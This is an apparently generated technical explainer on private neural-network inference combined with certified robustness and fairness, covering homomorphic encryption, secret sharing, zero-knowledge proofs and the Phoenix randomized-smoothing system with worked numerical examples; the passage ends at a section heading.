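# Private inference with certified robustness and fairness: encrypted queries, secret models and checkable guarantees

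## The parties, the encryption tools and the guarantees

Private inference uses cryptography to run a machine-learning model on a client's data without showing the data to whoever runs the model. Some methods also keep the model secret from the client. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee about a model or one of its predictions, for instance that no small change to the input could have altered the answer, or that similar people get similar decisions. The two are awkward to combine because computing or checking a certificate ordinarily involves inspecting the model's weights and the input, which private inference is meant to hide. In *Private and Reliable Neural Network Inference*, Jovanović, Fischer and colleagues (2022) presented Phoenix, to their knowledge the first system to offer both. More have appeared since, several in 2026.

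Suppose a bank sells loan decisions made by a neural network that it trained on its own lending history. A client sends in a financial record, with details such as income, debts and payment history, and gets back "approve" or "reject". The same setup would apply to a hospital selling risk predictions, but with different records.

The client wants to hide the record from the bank. The client also wants some assurance that the answer came from the model the bank advertises and did not depend on something trivial, such as how the form rounds income or which of two nearly identical people was asking.

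The bank wants to hide the weights because they are valuable property. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, add that an attacker who has the weights can mount stronger attacks, and that weights can leak information about the training data, which for a hospital could mean breaking health-privacy law. If the bank tells a regulator that every automated decision is fair, it also needs assurance that clients cannot tamper with the procedure behind that claim. Jovanović and colleagues keep the whole certification on the server partly because a client who could set its parameters could use the service to extract unfair predictions.

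Another party is an outside auditor, such as a financial regulator, who wants assurance about the whole model because they care about people who have never applied as well as those who have. Auditors often have nothing to hide, but they may need to keep their test records secret because the records may belong to real people, and because a bank that knows which cases the auditor will check can prepare for only those cases.

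### Fully homomorphic encryption

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a party compute on encrypted values without decrypting them. The client encrypts the record and sends it to the bank, the bank evaluates its network on the ciphertexts, and the client decrypts the encrypted result. Only the client holds the secret key.

van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues (2010), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers*, gave a scheme simple enough to run by hand. The secret key is an odd number $p$. To encrypt a bit $m$, pick a random $q$ and a small random $r$ and send

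$$c = pq + 2r + m.$$

The client decrypts $c$ by dividing it by $p$ and checking whether the remainder is odd or even. If $p = 101$, encrypting a 1 with $q = 7$ and $r = 3$ gives 714, and encrypting another 1 with $q = 5$ and $r = 2$ gives 510. Someone who sees only 714 and 510 can multiply them to get 364,140. The client divides that by 101 and gets a remainder of 35, which is odd, so the product of the two hidden bits is 1. Addition works too, since the sum, 1,224, leaves a remainder of 12, which is even, and 1 + 1 is 0 modulo 2.

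The remainders 7 and 5 hold the message plus some random noise. Addition adds the remainders and multiplication multiplies them, so the noise grows with use. Multiplying by a third encrypted 1, with remainder 3, should give a remainder of 105, but this exceeds 101 and wraps around to 4, which decrypts to 0 instead of 1. Longer keys allow more multiplications in a row, but the number is always limited. Bootstrapping refreshes a ciphertext so that the computation can continue, but it has traditionally been very slow. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reduced the time to 7.5 milliseconds on graphics processors.

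Neural networks compute with real numbers rather than bits, so most work on private inference with FHE uses CKKS, a scheme named after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. One CKKS ciphertext holds a long vector, typically of 16,384 numbers or more, and the scheme supports only slot-by-slot addition, slot-by-slot multiplication and rotation of the whole vector. For example, rotating an encrypted $[a, b, c]$ one place to the right and multiplying by $[2, 3, 1]$ gives a ciphertext that decrypts to $[2c, 3a, b]$. A linear layer reduces to many such steps. Decryption returns only an approximation of the message, because rounding and encryption each add a small error (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026, *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*).

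The secrecy of CKKS depends on the difficulty of Ring Learning with Errors (Ring-LWE), which is roughly the problem of telling noisy multiples of a secret from random values. A good enough algorithm would break it, so *A Survey on Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Inference* (Baranski, 2024) is mistaken in calling the privacy of homomorphic encryption information-theoretic, meaning that no amount of computing power could break it. This distinction has mattered more since November 2026, when Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm that attacks some versions of Ring-LWE in quasi-polynomial time. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the attack needs far more resources than older ones against the current post-quantum standards, and Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers. CKKS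 uses different parameters from those standards, so the comparison does not carry over directly. Still, an attack that needs a large quantum computer is no present danger to a loan application, though it could matter for a medical record that has to stay secret for decades.

The bank does nearly all the computation. The client encrypts the query and decrypts the answer, with a single round trip between them. But Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 20 CKKS frameworks for language models, put encrypted inference at roughly four orders of magnitude slower than unencrypted inference. Jayashankar and colleagues needed 43 seconds to process a prompt with Llama3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, before the first word of the answer. De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, has since announced a preview from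 the company Belfort that runs a model of that size at two tokens per second. The networks in the certification literature are far smaller, but a certificate can require running one of them a great many times on the same record.

None of this shows that the bank ran the right model. Jayashankar and colleagues state in their threat model that FHE provides confidentiality but does not by itself guarantee integrity. Anybody can encrypt under a public key, so the bank could ignore the record and send back an encrypted "reject", which the client would decrypt as a well-formed answer. The usual protections against tampering, such as signatures and authentication codes, fit badly here because they detect changes to a message, and FHE works by letting the server change it. According to *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), most research on FHE assumes a server that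 follows the rules and leaves integrity aside.

Encrypting the record does not automatically hide the model either. In the toy scheme, suppose the bank's secret is whether it computes AND or OR of the client's two bits. AND is the product, and OR is the sum plus the product. With two 1s, the answer is 1 either way. But the client, who holds the key, also sees the remainder, which is 35 for AND and 47 for OR, so the noise reveals which one the bank computed. Van Dijk and colleagues define circuit privacy to mean that the returned ciphertext reveals nothing about the computation beyond its output, even to the holder of the secret key. A system has to add this property deliberately. Phoenix, for example, does not claim to keep the model private.

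### Secure two-party computation

In secure two-party computation (2PC), two parties compute a joint result from their private inputs and learn only the agreed output. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) uses 2PC in SecureCROWN, a system in which a model owner and a data owner check robustness together. Its basic technique is additive secret sharing, which splits a secret number into two random-looking shares, one for each party, that add up to the secret in wrap-around arithmetic. Real systems wrap at a large power of two, but an example that wraps at 100 is easier to read.

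Suppose the client's record is the number 7, the bank's model is a single weight, 6, and all sums are taken modulo 100. The client splits 7 into two shares, keeping 49 and sending the bank 58, since 49 + 58 = 107, which wraps to 7. Every possible record is equally compatible with 58, so, unlike with a ciphertext, even unlimited computing power could not recover the record from that share alone. The bank likewise splits 6, keeping 83 and sending the client 23. To add the record and the weight, each party adds the two shares it holds. The bank gets 41 and the client gets 72, which sum to 113 and wrap to 13.

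Multiplication takes preparation. Before the protocol starts, a helper called the dealer hands out shares of two random numbers and of their product, a so-called Beaver triple. Here the numbers are $a = 5$, $b = 3$ and $ab = 15$. The bank holds the shares 61, 33 and 90, and the client holds 44, 70 and 25. The two parties then exchange just enough to reveal $e = 7 - 5 = 2$ and $d = 6 - 3 = 3$. Because $a$ and $b$ are random, $e$ and $d$ give nothing away. Now

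$$7 \times 6 = (a + e)(b + d) = ab + d\,a + e\,b + e\,d,$$

and every term on the right is either public or something the parties hold in shares. The bank computes 90 + 3·61 + 2·33 + 2·3 = 345, which wraps to 45. The client computes 25 + 3·44 + 2·70 = 297, which wraps to 97. Their sum is 142, or 42.

Both parties must compute and stay online, since each successive layer of multiplications requires another exchange of messages. Baranski cites 560 megabytes of traffic for one run of the image network ResNet-32 under one protocol of this family. Alternatively, the client can split the record into shares for two servers and go offline. This spares the client the work, but privacy then depends on the servers never combining their shares.

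SecureCROWN's dealer is a similar weak point. If the dealer told the bank that $a = 5$, the bank could add the public $e = 2$ and recover the record. Song and colleagues therefore assume that the dealer colludes with nobody, and they suggest replacing it with trusted hardware or a further two-party protocol. The protocol also does not check whether the inputs are genuine. A bank can secret-share the weights of a model it has never deployed, and 2PC will correctly compute the result for that model.

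### Zero-knowledge proofs and commitments

A zero-knowledge proof (ZKP) shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The prover, here usually the bank, produces the proof, and the verifier checks it. ZKPs about secret models normally start from a commitment, a short published value that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. Zhong and colleagues require a commitment to be hiding, so that nobody can read the secret from it, and binding, so that the prover cannot later produce a different secret that matches it.

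The Pedersen commitment, a textbook construction, lets people compute with hidden numbers without revealing them. Suppose a bank's model has two weights, 3 and 2, and the bank computes commitments modulo 23. To commit to a weight $w$, the bank picks a random blinding number $r$ and publishes $2^w \cdot 3^r$. With blinding numbers 5 and 4, the published values are 12 and 2. An applicant with the features (2, 1) has a score of 2·3 + 1·2 = 8. The bank announces this score and the combined blinding number, 2·5 + 1·4 = 14, which reduces to 3 because exponents wrap at 11. Anyone can then check that the commitments and the announced numbers give the same result. The commitments combine to $12^2 \cdot 2 = 288$, which is 12 modulo 23, and the announced numbers give $2^8 \cdot 3^3 = 6912$, which is also 12 modulo 23. The verifier learns the score and nothing about the weights beyond what the score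 implies.

With numbers this small the bank could cheat, because a score of 9 with blinding number 7 passes the same check. Finding such a false opening means solving a discrete logarithm problem. Trial and error is enough modulo 23, but ordinary computers can't solve the problem for numbers of around a thousand digits. Soundness therefore means only that no prover *with bounded computing power* can get a false statement accepted. Completeness means that an honest proof always passes.

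The prover does most of the computation. PANDA, the system of Zhong and colleagues, takes 5 minutes to prove local robustness for a network of 2.9 million parameters and 10 seconds to verify the proof. Verification is therefore fast enough for an auditor, and because the proofs are publicly verifiable, anyone else can check them too.

In PANDA, the prover and the verifier openly agree on the input, so the proof hides only the model. In general, a ZKP hides data from the verifier but not from the prover, who needs the data to write the proof. The proof also covers only the committed weights, and the commitment cannot show whether the bank uses those weights for the next client.

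### Semi-honest and malicious parties

Security claims depend on how badly the parties are assumed to behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from everything it sees. For example, a semi-honest bank runs the advertised model and then studies the logs. A malicious party may also break the protocol. A malicious bank might run a model that needs less compute than the advertised one, or show the auditor a fair model and use another for customers.

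SecureCROWN and Cerium assume semi-honest parties. Phoenix assumes a semi-honest server and an active adversary on the client's side who corrupts the input data, which covers both deliberate tampering and measurement error. Baranski finds that most work on private inference uses the semi-honest model because it has less overhead.

If the assumption fails, the consequences depend on the tool. Under FHE, the record stays secret even from a cheating bank, provided the bank never learns how its tampered answers decrypt, but the client cannot trust the answer. In the secret-sharing example, a bank that adds 5 to its last share turns 42 into 47, and the client cannot tell. The soundness guarantee of ZKPs, by contrast, already covers a malicious prover.

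The semi-honest assumption is fairly mild for plain predictions, since a bank has commercial reasons to return good ones. It is much stronger when the output is a certificate of fairness, because the protocol then relies on the honesty of the bank, the party with the most to gain from a false certificate.

### Why comparisons and branches cost so much

A neural network alternates weighted sums with a simple non-linear function, most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. At the end it picks the class with the largest raw score, or logit, a step called argmax. All three tools are well suited to weighted sums, but not to ReLU or argmax. Certificates also consist largely of operations that don't suit the tools, such as counting votes, testing thresholds, and choosing one formula for positive numbers and another for negative ones.

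Under FHE the bank cannot see the value it would have to branch on. Bian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of more than 125 works, treat this blindness to the data as the basic constraint on every program that runs over FHE. The standard way round it is to compute both branches and blend them. With an encrypted bit $b$, "if $b$ then $A$ else $B$" becomes

$$b \cdot A + (1 - b) \cdot B.$$

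The program computes both sides of each choice, so ten nested choices can mean computing 1,024 outcomes. It also has to compute the bit $b$ by comparing two numbers. CKKS can only evaluate polynomials, and comparison is not a polynomial operation, so designers approximate it with polynomials that require many successive multiplications. They either approximate ReLU in the same way, over a range fixed in advance, or train the network with a substitute, such as Phoenix's $c_2x^2 + c_1x$ with learned coefficients.

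A single secret share does not reveal the size of the secret. The client's 7 became the shares 49 and 58, and neither share alone reveals whether the secret is above or below 5. A comparison therefore needs a special sub-protocol, and Song and colleagues note that a direct translation of robustness checking would call it once for every neuron. *EncFormer* (2026) and *CryptoGen* (2026), two systems for private language models, both start from the resulting hybrid design, which uses FHE for the large matrix products and interactive computation for the non-linear steps. Every conversion between the two adds overhead.

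ZKPs work in modular arithmetic, where "less than" has no meaning, since 22 and −1 are the same number modulo 23. To prove that a value is not negative, a prover shows that it appears in a public table of the integers from 0 to some maximum. To prove that $y = f(x)$ for a non-linear $f$, the prover shows that the pair $(x, y)$ appears in a table of $f$. Real numbers must first be converted to scaled integers (quantization), so 1.37 becomes 137 at a scale of 100, and every later rounding step also needs a proof. The prover has a large advantage because it knows the data, so it can run a long search in the clear and then prove only that the result satisfies a few inequalities. PANDA gets much of its speed this way. FHE and 2PC don't offer the same shortcut when nobody holds all the inputs in the clear.

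Running modern networks under FHE takes a lot of computation, but it is possible. Al Badawi and colleagues survey 20 frameworks that have run whole language models, and they note that other recent surveys had earlier judged the non-linear functions in modern networks infeasible under FHE.

### Robustness and fairness in formulas

Write $F(x)$ for the class the model predicts on input $x$. The model is locally robust at $x$ within distance $R$ if

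$$F(x + \delta) = F(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p < R.$$

This means that every input closer to $x$ than $R$ gets the same answer. The subscript $p$ specifies the distance measure, which is ordinary straight-line distance for $p = 2$ and the largest change to any single feature for $p = \infty$. If a loan record has 20 features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, a guarantee at $p = \infty$ with $R = 0.01$ keeps the answer the same even if all 20 shift by almost 0.01 at once. A $p = 2$ guarantee needs a radius of $0.01 \cdot \sqrt{20}$, about 0.045, to give the same protection.

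A certified radius is a distance within which some method has proved local robustness. It is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, and it can be much smaller than that distance. Deciding local robustness exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so practical methods compute bounds instead.

Individual fairness is the requirement that similar people receive similar decisions. Jovanović and colleagues use the usual formalization,

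$$d_y\big(F(x_1), F(x_2)\big) \le L \cdot d_x(x_1, x_2) \quad \text{for all } x_1, x_2,$$

where $d_x$ measures how different two people are, $d_y$ measures how different their decisions are, and $L$ is a constant. With only "approve" and "reject" available, let $d_y$ be 0 for equal decisions and 1 for different ones. Two applicants closer than $1/L$ must then get the same decision, because a difference of 1 would break the inequality. That is local robustness again, with a distance that somebody has chosen for ethical reasons. If $d_x$ ignores age, two applicants who differ only in age are at distance zero and the model has to treat them alike. Everything hangs on $d_x$, and no cryptographic proof can show that a bank picked a reasonable one.

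Group fairness compares statistics across demographic groups. Its simplest version, demographic parity, requires

$$\big|\Pr[F(X) = \text{approve} \mid A = 0] - \Pr[F(X) = \text{approve} \mid A = 1]\big| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $A$ marks membership of a group. If the bank approves 60% of one group and 52% of another, the gap is 8 percentage points, and the model passes at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and fails at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Jovanović and colleagues suggest that one could see individual fairness as the stronger notion, since a model with equal rates for two large groups can still mistreat a subgroup or a single person. But it does not imply group fairness. If one group has lower incomes on average and $d_x$ counts income, a model can treat every pair of similar applicants alike and still approve that group far less often.

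### What a certificate covers

Local robustness is a property of a model at one input. It suits the client, who cares about one record, but someone has to establish it again for each query, on data the bank may not see. The auditor wants a statement about the whole model. Group fairness is always a property of the whole model, relative to some population, and so is individual fairness as written above, because its definition includes "for all". A bank can compute a whole-model certificate once, without encryption, on its own machines. It must then convince outsiders who cannot see the weights that the certificate is valid and that it belongs to the model that answers queries.

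No classifier that gives more than one answer can be robust on every input, because it has a decision boundary, and two inputs on either side of that boundary can be arbitrarily close. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a guarantee for the whole model that avoids this problem by letting the model abstain. Any two inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ get the same answer unless the model abstains on at least one of them. In the loan example, abstaining could mean passing the case to a human.

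Certificates can also be either deterministic or probabilistic. SecureCROWN uses linear bound propagation, a deterministic method that encloses each activation between two straight lines. It returns "robust" or "unknown", where "unknown" may only mean that the bounds were too loose. Randomized smoothing is probabilistic. It classifies many noisy copies of the input and certifies the majority answer with a statistical test, abstaining if the test does not pass. The guarantee may fail with probability at most $\alpha$, so an $\alpha$ of 0.1% allows up to a thousand false guarantees on average over a million loan decisions. The guarantee also applies to the majority vote, which is a somewhat different classifier from the network the bank trained.

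A certificate of either kind covers all of the infinitely many inputs in a region, whatever method an attacker uses to search it. A test score is an average over a sample. If a bank attacks its own model on 10,000 records and 97% of the answers hold, it has learned only how the model handled those attacks on those records. Cullen and colleagues describe a long series of defences that did well on such tests until somebody tried a new attack.

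A certificate does not show that the answer is right. Cullen and colleagues stress that a manipulated input can receive a certificate as easily as a clean one, because the guarantee concerns only the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer. Their extreme case is a classifier that always predicts the same class, which is certifiably robust everywhere but useless. Similarly, a bank's lending model that rejects every applicant is robust at every input, satisfies individual fairness under any $d_x$ and has an approval gap of zero. The bank therefore still needs an accuracy figure alongside the certificate, and if the model is secret, someone has to vouch for that figure too.

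For each system, we therefore ask who sees what, what the guarantee covers, who receives it, and whom they must trust for it to hold. Suppose the bank runs everything under FHE and returns an encrypted "approve, certified robust". The bank does not see the record. The client receives a statement about a small region around that record, and the auditor receives nothing. The only evidence that any certification took place is the bank's word.

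## Certifying robustness on encrypted inputs: the Phoenix system

In Phoenix, the client uploads one encrypted input and receives one ciphertext, which decrypts either to a class with a robustness guarantee or to an abstention. The bank certifies the answer with randomized smoothing, which suits FHE because it only requires running the network forwards many times and counting the outputs. A variant certifies individual fairness by changing the shape of the noise added to the input.

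### How noisy copies give a certificate

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that Phoenix relies on. Start with any classifier $F$ and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature of the input. The smoothed classifier $G$ returns the answer that $F$ gives most often over all such noise:

$$G(x) = \arg\max_j \Pr[F(x+\varepsilon) = j], \quad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

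The noisy copies form a cloud around $x$. A small change to $x$ moves the cloud slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap and the vote can shift only a little.

To see how little, suppose $F$ answers $k$ on a share $p$ of the cloud, with $p$ above one half, and an attacker then moves $x$ by $\delta$. The worst case is a classifier that loses as many votes for $k$ as possible from that move. Cohen and colleagues show that this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with $x$ on the side of class $k$. Along the direction of $\delta$ the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a share $p$ of it to fall on $k$'s side, the boundary has to lie at distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Once the attacker has moved $x$ towards the boundary by $\|\delta\|_2$, the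 share that still answers $k$ is

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Any other classifier with the same $p$ keeps at least as many votes, so $G$ returns $k$ everywhere within that distance. The bound is tight, meaning that no one can certify a larger radius from $p$ alone.

Phoenix uses the formula in reverse. The bank first picks the radius $R$, then checks whether $p$ exceeds the threshold $\tau = \Phi(R/\sigma)$. The main experiment of Jovanović and colleagues uses the MNIST images of handwritten digits, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $R = 0.34$, so $\tau = \Phi(0.68) \approx 0.75$. If $F$ assigns the same digit to more than three quarters of the cloud, $G$ gives that digit for every image within distance 0.34 of the original.

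A distance of 0.34 is small. If pixels run from 0 to 1, as is usual, an attacker staying within that distance could change one pixel by about a third, or all 784 pixels by 0.012 each. The noise is far larger, with a typical length of 14. The guarantee also applies only to this measure of distance. Cullen and colleagues note that such guarantees are unlikely to cover rotated or shifted images, and moving a digit sideways by one pixel can easily change the image by more than 0.34.

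Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the bank estimates it by sampling. It first runs the network on $n_0$ noisy copies of the input to guess the leading class $k$, then on $n$ fresh copies to count the votes for $k$. It uses fresh copies because a class may lead the first count by chance, and reusing those votes could make the estimate of $p$ too high.

The bank uses a one-sided binomial test with the null hypothesis that $p = \tau$, the highest value at which the guarantee is not justified. If the probability of getting at least the observed number of votes under this hypothesis is at most $\alpha$, the bank rejects the hypothesis and issues the guarantee. Otherwise it abstains.

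For MNIST, Phoenix uses $n_0 = 32$, $n = 128$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, and it raises the threshold from 0.75 to 0.76 for a reason explained below. A class with a true share of exactly 0.76 would get at least 111 votes with probability 0.19%, which is above the 0.1% limit set by $\alpha$, and at least 112 with probability 0.09%, which is below it. So the bank needs 112 of the 128 votes, or 87.5%.

That is well above 76% because the sample is small. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies for the test, and with that many, about 76.4% of the votes would be enough. Suppose $F$ gives the right digit on 80% of the cloud around some image. That is above 76%, so the image should get a certificate, but with 128 copies it would get one in only about 2% of runs. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Phoenix uses 64 copies and needs 59 votes.

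An attacker can also try to make the bank abstain. Within the certified radius, the attacker cannot change the answer of $G$, but they may be able to alter the input so that the vote is closer and the bank abstains.

### From one ciphertext to 160 noisy copies

Phoenix uses CKKS without bootstrapping, which the Phoenix paper described as largely impractical in 2022. The bank therefore has to fix in advance how many multiplications can follow one another, a limit that the plain algorithm doesn't have. Every operation gets slower as this limit, called the multiplicative depth, rises, so much of the design aims to keep it low.

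The client encrypts the image once, in a ciphertext with 65,536 slots. The bank fills the empty slots with copies by rotating the ciphertext and adding the rotated version to the original. For MNIST, 32 copies fit in one ciphertext, so the 128 voting copies take four ciphertexts and the 32 preliminary copies take a fifth. Each copy holds the image twice in a row because the bank multiplies by the weight matrix through repeated rotations, and pixels that leave one end of a block must reappear at the other.

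Ordinary encrypted inference would leave most of these slots unused. The bank cannot pack several clients' queries into one ciphertext because the clients have different keys, and a single client usually sends one query at a time. Smoothing can use the extra slots because it needs many runs on the same record under the same key.

Next the bank draws the Gaussian noise unencrypted and adds it to the encrypted copies. This addition takes less computation than any other operation in CKKS. The bank knows the noise but not the image, so it learns nothing from this step.

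The network then processes all the copies, with the quadratic activation in place of ReLU. Each copy produces ten logits, which take up much less room than 784 pixels. The bank gathers the logits into a single ciphertext so the computationally intensive next step runs only once for the whole batch.

### Finding the largest logit with polynomials

To count votes, the bank must turn each set of logits into a vote, a vector with a 1 for the largest logit and 0 everywhere else. Phoenix does this with the ArgmaxHE algorithm, which reduces the problem to the sign function, which is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. CKKS can approximate this function by repeatedly applying low-degree polynomials.

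A simple polynomial of this kind is $(3x - x^3)/2$. Applied repeatedly to 0.1, it gives 0.150, then 0.223, then 0.328, and after eight rounds 0.998. Starting from −0.1, it gives the same numbers with a minus sign. Phoenix uses two polynomials of higher degree. The first quickly pushes small values away from zero, and the second then brings them close to 1 or −1.

Jovanović and colleagues trace the algorithm on the four logits 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The bank rotates the vector by one place, subtracts it from the original and takes the sign of each difference, which compares every logit with its right-hand neighbour. It then does the same for rotations by two and three places, so that every logit is compared with every other one.

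| Step | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Signs after rotating by 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Signs after rotating by 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Signs after rotating by 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum of signs | 1 | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| Divide by 6, subtract 1/3 | −1/6 | 1/6 | −1/2 | −5/6 |
| Sign again | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Add 1, halve | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

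The largest logit is greater than each of the other three, so its comparisons sum to 3, and every other slot has a lower sum. The rescaling puts zero between the highest and second-highest sums, and applying the sign function again separates them.

The comparisons for different rotations don't depend on one another, so the bank can run them in parallel. Only two sign evaluations must run in sequence, however many classes there are, but they use most of the depth. By the paper's formula, the whole MNIST computation needs a depth of 53, of which ArgmaxHE accounts for 45 and the network itself for 5.

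### Counting the votes and testing the count

Adding up the vote vectors takes only rotations and additions. Guessing the leading class from the preliminary count is harder, because the bank would have to run ArgmaxHE on each of the 32 preliminary copies, add the votes, and run ArgmaxHE again on the totals. The second run would nearly double the depth.

Phoenix avoids this with a shortcut called soft preliminary counting. The bank averages the logits of the preliminary copies and runs ArgmaxHE once on the average. This can pick a different class than a proper vote would. If two copies have logits (2, 1) and a third has (0, 5), the first class wins the vote by two to one, but the second has the higher average. A wrong guess reduces accuracy but doesn't affect soundness, because the guessed class still has to pass the test on the fresh copies. A wrong class will almost always fail that test,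 and the bank will abstain.

The binomial test itself involves the incomplete beta function, which would be very awkward to evaluate on encrypted numbers. But the bank knows $n$, $\tau$ and $\alpha$, and more votes always mean stronger evidence. So it can work out the required number of votes beforehand, without encryption, and the test reduces to a subtraction. The bank computes

$$\text{ret} = k_{\text{1hot}} \cdot \big(\text{counts} - (\text{target} - 1)\big),$$

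where $k_{\text{1hot}}$ is the encrypted vector that marks the guessed class and multiplication goes slot by slot.

With the MNIST target of 112, the bank subtracts 111 from every count. If the guessed digit is 7 and it got 120 votes, the client decrypts a vector with 9 in the slot for 7 and zeros elsewhere, and the positive number means the guarantee holds. If the 7 got 105 votes, the slot contains −6 and the client has to discard the prediction. The client therefore learns the exact vote count, which is more than the certificate requires. The bank could hide the count with one more sign evaluation, but Jovanović and colleagues left that out to save depth.

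### When a guarantee can be false

Besides the chance $\alpha$ of an unlucky sample, Phoenix has to allow for failures of the sign approximation. The total error bound is

$$\xi = \alpha + \beta_R + \beta_D,$$

where $\beta_R$ and $\beta_D$ are upper bounds on how often the logits break two conditions.

The range condition requires all logits to lie in an interval fixed in advance, from −80 to 60 for MNIST. The bank scales this interval to 0 to 1, so every difference between logits lies between −1 and 1, where the approximation works. Outside that range, the polynomials' outputs can grow very large. Applied twice, the simple polynomial above turns 3 into −9 and then into 351. To choose the interval, Jovanović and colleagues took 200 training images with extreme logits, used an attack to make those logits more extreme, added noise and left a margin.

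The difference condition requires any two logits of the same copy to be at least $D$ apart, with $D = 0.0056$ for MNIST, which becomes 0.00004 after scaling. A smaller gap may not grow to 1 or −1 in the available rounds. The simple polynomial, for instance, raises 0.001 only to 0.026 in eight rounds.

To estimate how often these conditions fail, the authors ran the network on test images and took the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for each failure rate. For the difference condition, they counted an image as a failure only if at least 1% of its logit vectors had a near-tie. To cover the rarer near-ties, they raised $\tau$ from 0.75 to 0.76, which increases the number of votes required in the MNIST setting from 111 to 112.

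The resulting $\xi$ is 0.0028 for MNIST and 0.012 for CIFAR-10. Sampling error contributes only 0.001 to each. On CIFAR-10, the bound allows about 12 false guarantees in 1,000 queries, 11 of them from the encrypted approximation. The bound holds with 90% confidence, because each of the two intervals has a 5% chance of missing the true rate.

The two failure rates apply to inputs that resemble the test set, but a robustness certificate is supposed to hold against an attacker who chooses inputs deliberately. Such an attacker could look for an image whose logits fall outside the range, where the output of ArgmaxHE is meaningless. The attack used to set the range makes these images harder to find, but the theorem doesn't rule them out.

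The theorem also leaves out the small errors that CKKS adds to every computation. The authors used a known technique to remove the largest source of these errors and treated the rest as negligible. This is reasonable for the votes, which only have to round to the right whole number, but less obviously safe for a proof, since even ordinary floating-point errors can make a certificate wrong. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) built a classifier for which standard smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 around a point even though an input at distance 0.82 gets a different answer.

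Voráček and Hein exploit the fact that rounding limits the results a computer can get when it adds noise to a number $a$. Their classifier checks whether $x - a + a$ gives back exactly $x$. The check succeeds almost every time when the noise is centered on $a$, but only 46% of the time when it is centered on 0, so the majority vote changes. They used the same idea to construct a classifier with a certified radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, even though each image has an adversarial example within distance 1. For the ordinary classifiers they tested, a corrected procedure gave nearly the same certificates as the standard one.

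This attack does not apply directly to CKKS, which rounds differently, but it exploits the same gap between the exact Gaussian noise assumed in the proof and the rounded numbers used by the machine. The gap is probably little threat to an honest bank, but a bank that wanted false certificates could design a network to exploit it.

### Accuracy and agreement with unencrypted runs

Jovanović and colleagues tested robustness on a two-layer MNIST network with 32 hidden units and a three-layer CIFAR-10 network with 128 units in each hidden layer.

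| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise $\sigma$ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Certified radius $R$ | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy | 96.8% | 52.7% |
| Certified accuracy, as reported | 86.1% | 47.7% |
| Error bound $\xi$ | 0.0028 | 0.012 |
| Time per query | about 15 minutes | about 110 minutes |

Cohen and colleagues define certified accuracy as the share of inputs on which the answer is both correct and certified. The Phoenix paper uses the term for the share on which the system did not abstain, which includes wrong answers that passed the test. This is why its fairness model can have an accuracy of 81.6% and a "certified accuracy" of 95.7%. On CIFAR-10, the share of images with a correct and certified answer may be well below the reported 47.7%.

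More noise does not help at this radius. It lowers the threshold $\tau$ but also makes the digits harder to classify. Raising $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 1.5 while keeping $R$ at 0.34 reduced the share of MNIST images with a guarantee from 86.1% to 44.0%.

The Phoenix paper also tests whether encryption changes the result, by comparing runs on each image with and without encryption, using the same noise samples. Full encrypted runs were too slow to cover the test sets, so a simulation was used there that reproduces every approximation except the CKKS noise. Its final decision matched the unencrypted one for 100% of MNIST images and 99.98% of CIFAR-10 images. In runs with real encryption on 100 images per model, chosen to include many borderline cases, the final decisions all matched.

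The 100 real runs are the only direct evidence about CKKS noise. They produced no mismatches, but even if they had been a random sample, the true mismatch rate could still be as high as about 3%. Because the runs used deliberately chosen hard cases, the result is somewhat stronger than that.

The simulations also show why smoothing tolerates approximation so well. On MNIST, 92% of images had at least one near-tie among the logits of their noisy copies, but most of these were between two losing digits and made no difference. Only about 5% of images had a near-tie between the top two digits, and each such near-tie could affect at most one of the 128 votes. On CIFAR-10, soft preliminary counting picked a different leading class from the proper vote in about 5% of cases, but the system would have abstained on most of those images anyway.

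This tolerance suggests a version that needs less computation. Jovanović and colleagues cut the rounds for the first polynomial from six to three, which saves 12 levels of depth, and 99.77% of the MNIST decisions still matched. But the error bound no longer applies to that version, so only this test result would support its guarantees. Removing one of the two rounds of that polynomial in the second sign evaluation, however, left only 1.89% of decisions matching.

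### Where the time goes

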